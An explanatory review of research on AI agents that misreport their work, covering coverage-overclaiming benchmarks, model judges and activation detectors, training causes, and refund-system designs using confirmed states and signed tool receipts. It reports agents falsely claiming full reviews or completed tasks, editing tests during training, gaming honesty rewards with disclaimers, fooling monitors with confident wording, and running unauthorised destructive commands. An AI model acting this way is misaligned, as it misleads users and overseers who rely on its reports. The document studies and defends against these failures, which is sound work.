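Smyth and colleagues tested overclaiming by asking agents to review collections of files. The five tasks in their OverclaimBench included a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. Every collection was short enough for each of the commercial models to read at once. The researchers didn't break any tools or press the agent to finish, and the instructions asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. An agent that had skipped some files could therefore report honestly by saying so.

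Software measured what each agent had read. It identified lines of text that occurred in only one file and counted that file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output, which is a lenient test. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and only 366 (32.1%) touched all the files. For the other 774, a judging model compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent hadn't touched. The agent claimed full coverage in 409 of these runs (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). The table shows the results for eight of the models as percentages.

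| Model | Runs that touched all files | Incomplete runs: claimed full coverage | Incomplete runs: gap unmentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | 64.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0 | 56.4 | 39.7 | 3.8 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 24.4 |
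| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0 | 73.7 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| All twelve | 32.1 | 52.8 | 27.5 | 19.6 |

Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but it did not mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. A product that checked only for false statements would rate Grok far better than a user would who wanted to know what it had skipped. Gemini refused the three tasks that involved code, so its row covers only 40 runs.

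In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the model had opened every module, and it had never opened 85 of them.

These rates don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers deliberately made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The judging model gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the incomplete runs. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judging task was fairly simple because software had already identified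 the unread files.

### Delegation and missed defects

Agents can split a large review among subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each handle some of the files. Smyth and colleagues ran six models 1,200 more times, with instructions to use subagents in half the runs and to work alone in the other half.

| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
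| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

"Misleading" here covers both false claims of full coverage and unmentioned gaps. Smyth and colleagues emphasise the third row, which shows that delegation didn't make agents more open about their gaps. But the last row, which follows from the paper's counts, is more useful to a user who doesn't know which reviews are incomplete. Misleading reports became less common overall because more reviews were complete. The rise in the third row is hard to interpret, since the reviews that remained incomplete may have been different in kind.

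The files also contained planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The false claim therefore doesn't itself cause the missed defect, but it removes the user's reason to check the unread files.

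### Why model judges missed false successes

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model read each run and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with five prompts, measuring their performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

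No judge scored above 0.65, even when given a warning that agents sometimes claim work they haven't done. The highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the message, and 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Three of them were much more likely to rate a run as complete when the agent used confident wording than when it admitted failure, whatever the outcome. In AppWorld, where there is no closing message, Advani found that the judges treated long and complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. The best AUROC there for distinguishing false successes from honest failures was 0.54. Sonnet scored as low as 0.27, which means it usually ranked the two in the wrong order.

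The judges, which also included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are no longer among the strongest models. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at distinguishing exploited shortcuts from honest failure in a simulation where agents reconcile orders with delivery records. Stronger judges will therefore probably exceed 0.65 eventually.

A stronger judge can still fail if the text it reads is misleading. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its tools worked correctly, but the text they printed left out details such as search limits and caps on the number of results, so an agent could mistake a partial search for a complete one. In one test, the verifying models accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90. When the tools' text included the missing details, the models rejected all 90. A product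 can add such details without replacing the model.

### Simple classifiers

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers to recognise false successes. They weighted each word and pair of words in a run by how often it appeared there and how rare it was elsewhere, and learned which combinations marked a false success. The classifiers scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data. For AppWorld, the same method used the names of the agent's function calls instead of words and scored 0.95.

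The first figure may be somewhat high. Advani chose the false successes by their wording but did not filter the genuine ones this way, so a classifier could score higher by recognising the chosen phrases. To check for this, Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases and, in a separate test, the closing message. The score hardly changed in either test, though both used an easier split of the data.

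The AppWorld data contained only failed runs, so the classifier that scored 0.95 was separating agents that had written "success" from agents that had written "fail", which the status field already shows. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier separates false reports of success from true ones, which is what a product needs.

Even on tau2-bench, the classifier is useful mainly for choosing which runs somebody should check. If it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it catches 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the flagged runs are false alarms. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, so a company would need labelled examples from its own product. Even with more training, word statistics can't show whether a particular refund is in the ledger. Advani recommends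 comparing the report directly with the system's state where the stakes are high.

### Detecting false reports from internal activity

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tested whether these numbers could be used to detect a false report before the user receives it. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B.

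The researchers gave the models five kinds of task that couldn't be completed as requested, for example because a file reader was broken or the document didn't exist, and four kinds that could. One task was to download and summarise the proceedings of a 2033 physics meeting. Qwen3-14B saved a file containing only an error message, wrote a summary anyway, and reported that the work was complete. Of 3,210 usable runs, 940 ended in a false report of this kind. In 839 others, the agent honestly said it couldn't do the task or disclosed that it had used a substitute.

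The detector works as follows.

1. At each step of the run, software records the internal numbers from one layer of the model, at the last token it reads before writing.
2. The software combines the numbers from the first step, the current step and a weighted average of the two or three steps in between that came most recently.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to labelled runs, turns the result into a risk between 0 and 1.
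4. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the software tells the agent to check its claims against the evidence it obtained. The same check applies to the final report.

The detector's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, while two judging models scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the same runs. The detector was weaker on unfamiliar work. With no labelled examples of web research, it scored 0.50 on those tasks with Qwen3-8B, no better than guessing. A small set of examples raised this to 0.86.

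The next table gives the percentage of false reports on the impossible tasks. The "pressure" prompt told the agent not to give up, the neutral prompt omitted this, and the "honesty" prompt told it to report what it couldn't verify.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B, no detector | Qwen3-8B, detector and correction | Gemma3-12B, no detector | Gemma3-12B, detector and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 80.9 | 19.7 | 57.9 | 18.4 |
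| Neutral | 73.6 | 16.4 | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Honesty | 33.1 | 9.8 | 37.7 | 14.0 |

The honesty prompt alone, which any developer can add, reduced false reports a good deal, and the detector reduced them further. However, Xu and colleagues tested the correction only on tasks that the agent couldn't complete, so the results don't show how often it would make an agent deny work it had done. They also didn't compare it with asking the agent to check every report regardless of risk, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the detector and how much from the extra check.

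### Why models write false reports

Smyth and colleagues suspect that much of the problem comes from training. Developers refine a model by rewarding outputs that score well with a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. A grader that sees only the final report may score a claim that everything is done above an acknowledgement that something is missing. The model then learns to claim completion whether or not it has done the work.

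The experiments also suggest a second way a model can learn to report work it hasn't done. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports, it can't learn from the rewards to distinguish finishing the work from saying it is finished. The difference appears only later, when a real task is long enough that doing the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it.

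Some evidence supports the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model, so its account carries some weight, though it isn't a controlled comparison. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to evaluators but not correspondingly more correct. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect in a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learned to add assurances of success that raised its scores from judging models but not its accuracy.

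Training can also reward an agent for work it didn't properly do. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports measurements taken before safeguards were added. Agents read the code's history, which might contain the answer, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. These results don't show that rewarding such behavior leads to false reports.

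OpenAI tried to remedy the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading, which complicates the explanation. Perhaps the effect of training on impossible tasks didn't extend to tasks that were merely tedious. Smyth and colleagues didn't train any models, so they couldn't test either of their explanations.

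The evidence on difficulty is also mixed. If agents make false claims because the work takes a lot of effort, harder tasks should produce more of them. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. But in Advani's AppWorld data, false successes made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. The models in Advani's data were older, and a share of failures isn't a rate per task, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, they suggest that effort is an incomplete explanation.

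Some false reports originate in an agent's tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that the type of tool fault affected whether an agent failed openly or made up an answer more than the choice of model did. Agents typically accepted faulty data the first time they saw it, before any retry. A monitor that checked each tool's structured output reduced fabrication. Jeffries's tools caused a related problem by returning incomplete search results. An agent that repeats what such a result implies has little reason to suspect an error. A product's developers can remove these causes more easily than causes in the model's training.

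An agent may also stop checking material it recognises. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers think it reconstructed the standard proof from memory, but they regard this as an interpretation of the reports, not an established mechanism.

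None of these experiments shows that a model meant to deceive anyone. The labels in *Hacking or Just Failing?* describe behaviour, so they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for the same reason. A developer can correct a false report without knowing whether the model meant to deceive, by checking the report against the ledger or the log.

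If training is a large part of the cause, one remedy is to score the report separately from the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends checking each claim against the records, so that an agent that finished half the task gets credit for saying so. Withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress. The paper also warns that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Agents can also exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to do this, among other things.

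## Recording and displaying whether an event is confirmed

Ava told her customer that a refund had been paid when it had failed, because she took the assistant's reply as proof of payment. Better training would make such false replies rarer. A product can also prevent them from causing harm by storing each refund's status in a record that the assistant can read but not change, and by showing Ava that record.

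### Six states

The three states described earlier (claimed, attempted and confirmed) don't cover a refund that is still pending or one whose outcome is unknown. Six states cover most cases.

| State | Evidence | Software that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | a person, a document or the model has stated it | the code that stores messages |
| Requested | the log shows that the product sent the request | the code that executes tool calls |
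| Accepted | the payment service has taken on the refund but not completed it | the code that reads the service's answers |
| Confirmed | the service's own record shows the refund as complete | the code that reads the service's records |
| Failed | the service's own record or answer shows that it rejected the refund or couldn't complete it | the code that reads the service's records and answers |
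| Unknown | the product sent a request and can't establish the outcome | the code that executes tool calls, when its time limit runs out |

Keeping such states is established practice in ordinary software, though this exact list isn't a standard. For example, the payment interface in Yuno's *Unreferenced Refund Status* separates refunds that a provider has accepted from refunds it has delivered. An event can skip states. If Ben writes that a refund went out yesterday, the product marks the refund as claimed and can move it straight to confirmed if it finds the refund in the payment ledger.

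The model may propose a change to an event's state, but only the software may make it. If the model writes that a refund looks complete, the software checks the ledger and changes the state only if it finds the evidence in the table. The assistant should therefore have a tool that looks up a refund's status but none that changes it.

The model could still misreport a correct record. To prevent this, the assistant can put the refund's reference number in its reply, and the product can replace the number with a status line generated from the record. Ava would still be misled if the model wrote "All done!" above a line reading "unknown", so for payments the model should not describe the outcome.

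The evidence must also come from a record that the assistant can't write to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals. In its example, a firm's agent emails a document. The mail gateway's log confirms the delivery, but the permission is unconfirmed because the authorization server's log has no record of it.

### A refund that times out

Suppose order 118 cost £100 and Ava asks for a £40 refund. The product creates a random identifier for this refund, called an idempotency key, and saves it before sending anything.

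| Time | What happens | State | What Ava sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The product sends the request with its key | Requested | "Refund of £40 for order 118 requested. Waiting for the payment service." |
| 10:00:01 | The service accepts the request, but the connection drops before its answer arrives | Requested | the same message |
| 10:00:30 | The product stops waiting | Unknown | "We don't know yet whether this refund went through. Please don't send another. We're checking." |
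| 10:00:40 | The product finds the refund in the service's records, marked as pending | Accepted | "The payment service has accepted the £40 refund but hasn't completed it." |
| 14:10 | The service's record changes to succeeded | Confirmed | "The payment service completed the £40 refund at 14:10. The customer may not see it for 5 to 10 business days." |
| 14:10, if the bank rejects it | The service's record changes to failed | Failed | "The £40 refund failed. The customer hasn't received the money and needs another form of payment." |

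At 10:00:30 the product can't tell what went wrong. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* lists three possibilities: the request never reached the service, the service failed partway through, or it finished but its response was lost. If the response was lost and the product sends the request again without a key, the service treats it as a new refund and pays another £40. The payments company Stripe refuses refunds that total more than the original charge, according to its *Refund and cancel payments*, but that limit wouldn't prevent the second refund here because the two total £80 and the charge was £100.

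If a repeated request has the same key, the service returns its original answer without paying again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe returns an error if the second request has the same key but a different amount. Ordinary code should create the key and reuse it for every attempt at this refund. A model that writes a new tool call for each attempt might also write a new key, and the service could then pay the refund twice.

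Stripe's *Advanced error handling* sets out the limits of keys. In the first version of its interface, Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours. After that, the same key can start a second refund, so the product should stop retrying and look for the original one. Retrying also doesn't help after a general server error, because Stripe's software saves the error and returns it to every later attempt with that key. Stripe advises treating the outcome as undetermined, since the refund may have gone through, and the product must read the records to find out. The lost answer may have contained the refund's number, so Stripe recommends attaching the product's own identifier to the request to recognise the refund later.

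All of this is established engineering practice and works without a language model. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* describes the same kind of key for card payments. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI agents handle lost answers properly. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions, some agents receive written rules not to take a timeout as proof of failure and to report an outcome as uncertain if they can't check it. One of the study's simulated tools posts to four social networks and accepts a key for all of them, but only one network uses it, so the key gives no protection on the other three.

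### Late and changing records

If the product finds no refund at 10:00:40, the state has to stay unknown. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models decide whether to retry, explains that an empty result can mean the action failed, is still running, or finished but isn't visible yet. The test therefore checks each decision against all the outcomes that the visible evidence allows. An agent that retries without creating a duplicate still gets no credit if the evidence also fitted a completed action. A developer could apply the same standard to a product's logs, where lucky retries look the same as justified ones.

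How long to wait depends on the service. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, posts on one simulated network can take three minutes to appear. Once the documented delay has passed, an empty result is much better evidence that the action didn't happen, though a request that is still running could complete later. If the service can't rule this out, retrying with the same idempotency key is safer than retrying without it. If the service also doesn't support keys, a person should decide whether to retry.

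A confirmed refund can also fail later. Stripe says that a bank may take up to 30 days to return the money, for instance because the customer's account has closed. For some payment methods, Stripe marks a refund as succeeded when it expects the money to arrive, so the record would not support the statement "the customer has received £40". Wix's *Flow*, a guide to tracking refunds, warns that a refund can move to any status at any time. The product should store the time and source of each confirmation, keep checking the status, and tell Ava if it changes after she has informed the customer. It should add the new status as a separate entry and keep the old one, which explains what Ava told the customer.

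Payment services usually notify the product of changes, but these notices can arrive late and out of order. Cash App's *Event* documentation says that it retries delivery for up to 72 hours, so a notice that a refund is pending may arrive after the refund has succeeded. The product should compare when the events happened or read the current record again. It must also verify that the notice came from the payment service, as Stripe advises, or a stranger could mark a refund as confirmed.

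### Events outside the product

Some events have no record that the product can read. For example, Ben may write that Ava has resigned, or an email may report a breach of a supplier's account. Treating these claims as facts could cause trouble, such as if the assistant reassigns Ava's approvals. Until the product finds evidence, it should keep the event marked as claimed and store who claimed it and when.

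| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement | Ava resigned on Friday |
| Source | Ben's user ID, from his login |
| How the source knows | he heard it from a customer |
| Time of the event, according to the source | Friday |
| Time of the message | Monday, 09:12 |
| Independent evidence | none found by Monday, 09:15 |

The assistant can then write: "Ben said on Monday that Ava had resigned. The staff directory still lists her." Both sentences are true even if Ben is wrong. The directory may be out of date, so it doesn't refute him. A summary also has to preserve what Ben said, because attributing an altered claim to him would repeat the mistake in Apple's news summaries.

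Confirmation has to come from a source that doesn't depend on Ben. A record of Ava's resignation in the personnel system would be enough. Five colleagues who learned of it from Ben's message would not confirm it, and neither would a project page that the assistant wrote from that message. For the breach, the company could check its own login records or contact the supplier through an address it already had, since a link in the email might lead back to whoever sent it.

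Before a breach is confirmed, the assistant can forward the report to the security team, marked as unverified. Locking Ava's account is riskier, because if the assistant did that on an unconfirmed report, anyone could lock her out by sending a false warning. A person with authority over the account should decide whether to lock it.

Journalists and police have long attributed claims and sought independent confirmation, but software that applies these practices to an assistant's sources has been tested much less. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) built a filter that compares short sequences of words to group copies of the same web text before counting sources. It correctly grouped all 45 sets of three copied pages. In a further test, it recognised copies with about 15% of the wording changed, but only 40% of those with about 30% changed and none with about 45% changed. Language models routinely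 paraphrase, so such a filter could count one rumour reworded by three assistants as three sources, and a record of where each text came from is therefore better evidence of independence than its wording.

### Results from a process that never finished

When a summary replaces the history of a long session, it may drop the distinction between what the assistant saw and what it checked. A claim can then be treated as a fact, much as a model's text can be mistaken for a user's permission. The July 2026 paper *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a case in Claude Code.

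The user ran a script to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the answers in a file. The first two answers appeared on the screen, but a time limit stopped the script, with exit code 143, before it saved them. The summary listed both queries as completed, with their results. A new session, using a different version of Claude, accepted this, and so did a separate Claude chat when the user mentioned it. The file the user later opened contained only 11 failed queries, presumably from another run, since the stopped script had saved nothing.

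The paper's title says that such tools "fabricate" results, which seems too strong for this case. According to the paper, the answers had appeared on the screen, and the error was to treat them as saved and settled. "Completed" could mean either that a query had returned an answer or that the user could find the result in the file. A status record avoids this ambiguity if each entry names one event, such as "the file contains the answer to query A1".

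The paper proposes keeping each command's exit code next to its output, marking output as unconfirmed when the exit code shows an error, and comparing claimed results with the saved files. Comparing files is the most reliable of these. In another case from the same user, the assistant reported that a program that copied data between databases was working, when it had done nothing for twenty days because part of its code was missing. The program produced no error, so an exit code probably wouldn't have exposed the failure.

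This evidence comes from one heavy user over two days, so it can't show how often summaries go wrong. Databases have long used the proposed remedy. They don't treat a transaction as complete until they have permanently stored a record of it. An assistant product can leave outcomes out of the summary. The summary would contain the refund's reference number, and the product would look up the refund's current status when the session resumes.

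### Correcting the history but not the database

A developer may want to tidy an assistant's history by replacing a mistaken step with the correct one. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens if the mistake remains in the outside system. They used a benchmark in which an agent looks up values and enters them in a plan. They froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, changed the history in different ways while leaving the error in the plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

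| History that the next agent read | Remaining entries it got right |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| The mistaken step rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |

The agents did worse with the rewritten history than with the untouched one, even though the rewritten history contained the correct value. One possible explanation is that an agent doesn't return to a step that looks finished. That can't explain the whole loss, since more than half of it was in entries that the rewritten step didn't mention, and the researchers have no explanation for that part. Besides differing from the rewritten step in truthfulness, the note came as a message from the user and implied that work remained.

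A second experiment varied whether a database change had happened and whether the tool's message reported success. The table shows how often the agents then completed the whole task.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Message reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Message reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

False reports of failure also caused errors. When the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. With a refund, that would mean paying twice. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the model was told explicitly that no data had changed. A tool that has timed out should therefore return "outcome unknown" to both the model and Ava.

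Pakhomov and colleagues created these disagreements deliberately and didn't test a real summarising system, so the size of the effect in products is uncertain. The lesson is still easy to follow. If the ledger contradicts an earlier entry, the product should keep that entry and add a dated correction that includes what still needs doing.

### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt is a record of one tool call, written by the software that ran the call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes receipts that contain the tool's name, fingerprints of its input and output, the number of results, selected facts such as names or prices, and the time. Each receipt also includes a code computed with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

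The model then labels each claim in its reply by type, and software checks each claim according to its type. In the refund example, this might look as follows.

| Claim | Type | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| "This customer has had two earlier refunds" | tool output | the number in the receipt |
| "The customer seems annoyed" | inference | that the customer's emails are in a receipt |
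| "There are no other open orders" | absence | that the search returned nothing |
| "The bank's website reports delays" | outside source | that the assistant opened that website |

Basu tested this on 1,800 invented replies in four languages, and planted an error in two-thirds of the replies. The system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies. It was best at detecting tool calls that never happened (94%) and worst at detecting invented sources (78%). Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. The system also relies on the model to supply the labels, and between 8% and 15% of replies, depending on the model, came without them.

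Maxwell's system signs receipts in a separate process, so a compromised assistant can't reach the key. It distinguishes four outcomes of a call: success, an error from the tool, rejection before the tool ran, and a crash partway through. A small language model then looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and ordinary code searches for a matching receipt of success. The system also refuses to save the assistant's own statements to long-term memory as facts, and it blocked all 100 unauthorised attempts in its tests. It records a crash as "executed, not successful", which prevents a false report of success. But a product that displayed this as "failed" could prompt a double payment, so a crash should be classed as unknown.

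A receipt proves only what the tool returned. Maxwell notes that a faulty or dishonest server still gets a valid receipt for a false answer. A receipt can also accurately record the wrong action. Pakhomov and colleagues found that in 393 of 1,074 runs that an agent had declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value and a receipt correctly confirmed that this value had been entered.

Signed logs are established practice elsewhere in software, but AI vendors don't yet offer them consistently for tool calls. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity without signing each call, and that OpenAI checks the format of a call but doesn't sign it. A developer can add receipts without the vendor's help because the product's own code runs the calls.

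### Linking each claim to its evidence

An assistant could say that order 118 was refunded but attach a genuine receipt for order 117. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevent such swaps in *Actions with Receipts* by computing one fingerprint from the exact sentence, the passage that supports it, the version of the source, and every step the agent had already taken. Changing any of these invalidates the fingerprint.

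The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these parts for another. Storing citations and logs separately caught only 18% of the cases in which a claim had moved to another receipt, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. The joint fingerprint caught 99% of them.

This doesn't show that the passage supports the sentence. A simple rule that looked for shared words accepted all 16 claims designed to get past it. A more careful rule still accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test. For a refund, the product can avoid the problem by comparing an order number, an amount and a status, which requires no judgment about language. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses such mechanical checks where it can, and rejects a claim that fails one.

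Claims about a piece of work as a whole are harder to check this way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it tested the previous version. The paper's detector, GPT-6 Astra with a guide to common kinds of error, compares each claim with the log. On 419 real reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers judged the reports themselves and warn that they may have made some of the same errors as the detector.

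The paper also recommends that a report state which version it covers, the test conditions, and what remains unchecked. A coding agent might write that a startup test passed with a simulated client, but that startup in the real program still needs checking. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

To detect omissions, software needs a list of what should be there. If the assistant says it has cleared all of Ben's refunds, 38 receipts will look complete unless the software recorded at the start that there were 40 refunds. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) builds on this idea and withholds a verdict when evidence is missing, but its evaluation covered only 30 transactions.

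### Delay and false alarms

The cryptography takes almost no time. Basu's checks add about 12 milliseconds to a reply, and creating and verifying a receipt in Hu and colleagues' system takes less than a millisecond. Rereading outside sources takes longer, between 200 and 500 milliseconds in Basu's system, and a slow ledger can delay an answer by minutes. Ava needn't wait, because the product can show "accepted" at once and update the line later.

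False alarms are a bigger problem. In 60 live test runs, Maxwell's system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies. Seven of the 13 were honest reports of failure, of the form "attempted this, but it failed". On an earlier set of 250 examples, it had flagged only 10% of acceptable replies.

The rate would be worse in ordinary use, where false claims are presumably less common than in the test. If 5% of replies contained a false claim, a system with the live error rates would flag about 411 of every 1,000 replies, and only 48 of those flags would be correct. Labelling every claim without a receipt wouldn't be much better, because 71% of such claims in Basu's test were correct.

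Maxwell argues that a false alarm only means rewriting one reply, while a missed false claim can corrupt later work. That is reasonable if the software responds to an alarm by having the assistant check again. If Ava sees each warning herself, she will probably learn to ignore them, as people do with approval prompts. The product should show her warnings only for events with consequences, such as payments and access changes. For those events, it can usually read the record and show her the actual state.

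## Observation of assistants in everyday use

How often Ava would need such a warning depends on how often assistants go wrong in ordinary work. Logs of real sessions can help estimate that frequency, which incident reports and most experiments can't show. The largest public collections come from coding agents, which mostly work for one programmer at a time, so these logs are better evidence about ignored instructions and false reports than about one colleague using another's permissions.

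### What programmers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions that took place between September 2024 and April 2026, drawn from 1,639 code repositories. Most were chat histories that programmers saved with a tool called SpecStory and put in public repositories. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. About three-fifths of the sessions took place in a code editor, and the rest on the command line, where people tend to give agents larger tasks.

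The researchers counted an episode only if the programmer corrected the agent or objected in the chat. GPT-5.4 found and labelled the episodes in three passes.

1. It read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every apparent episode, with quotations. This produced 29,896 records.
2. It reread the records and discarded those that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118. Many of the discarded records accused the agent of skipping work that it might have done outside the visible chat. Others criticised the agent where the programmer hadn't complained.
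3. It labelled each remaining episode with what went wrong, the cause, the damage, and whether anyone put it right.

Two people checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine. To look for missed episodes, annotators rated 30 sessions for completeness on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. That suggests the method found most of the visible episodes, though the rating doesn't translate into a percentage. The labels are less reliable. In a sample, GPT-5.4 matched the researchers' agreed label for what went wrong 84% of the time, but matched their label for the severity of the damage only 64% of the time. The two researchers had agreed with each other on severity only 71% of the time.

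The table shows the main kinds of episode as percentages of all episodes. One episode can have several labels.

| What the agent did | All | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
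| Misdiagnosed a problem in the project | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Did more than the request called for | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |

The first row includes both trivial and serious cases. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the programmer had told them not to, while others ran destructive commands that nobody had authorised. In one case of doing too much, a user asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format even though the user wanted landscape. In a typical false report, a programmer asked for a full check that a feature worked, and the agent replied that all ten parts were complete. When the programmer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column.

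These percentages are shares of complaints. Per 100 sessions, there were about 30 broken constraints, 18 false reports and 8 unrequested extensions of the task, and some sessions contained several of these problems.

In 90.5% of episodes the programmer lost only time or trust, and in another 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. GPT-5.4 classed 11 episodes (0.07%) as damage that was hard to reverse. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. In one, the agent's changes to a login service destroyed existing users' data. The count is uncertain because GPT-5.4 got severity wrong more often than any other label. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions, lasting damage was below 2% of episodes, which is still low but a much looser limit than 0.07%.

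Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe on their own, since programmers were catching the mistakes. In 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after someone objected. This figure is high partly because a mistake that the agent corrected before anyone complained would usually not count as an episode. The warning still seems right, especially for command-line sessions, where damage more often reached systems outside the code.

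### Fewer complaints, but a different mix

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes fell by about 12 per 100 user messages, based on a fitted trend line. Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, while faulty code and misdiagnoses made up a shrinking one.

The number of false reports can fall even as their share of episodes grows. If episodes fell from 100 to 50 while the share of false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to about 12.

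The evidence that the share is growing is also weaker for false reports than for broken constraints. The rise in the share of broken constraints was statistically significant both in editors and on the command line, but the rise for false reports was significant only when Tang and colleagues combined the two settings. Command-line sessions had more false reports and became more common late in the period, so the changing mix could explain part of the rise.

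The researchers suggest that developers can easily reward a model for writing code that passes tests, but find it harder to reward it for obeying a user's constraints or reporting honestly. This fits what Smyth and colleagues suspect about training. The idea can't be tested with the logs, because the models, the users and their tasks all changed during the same months.

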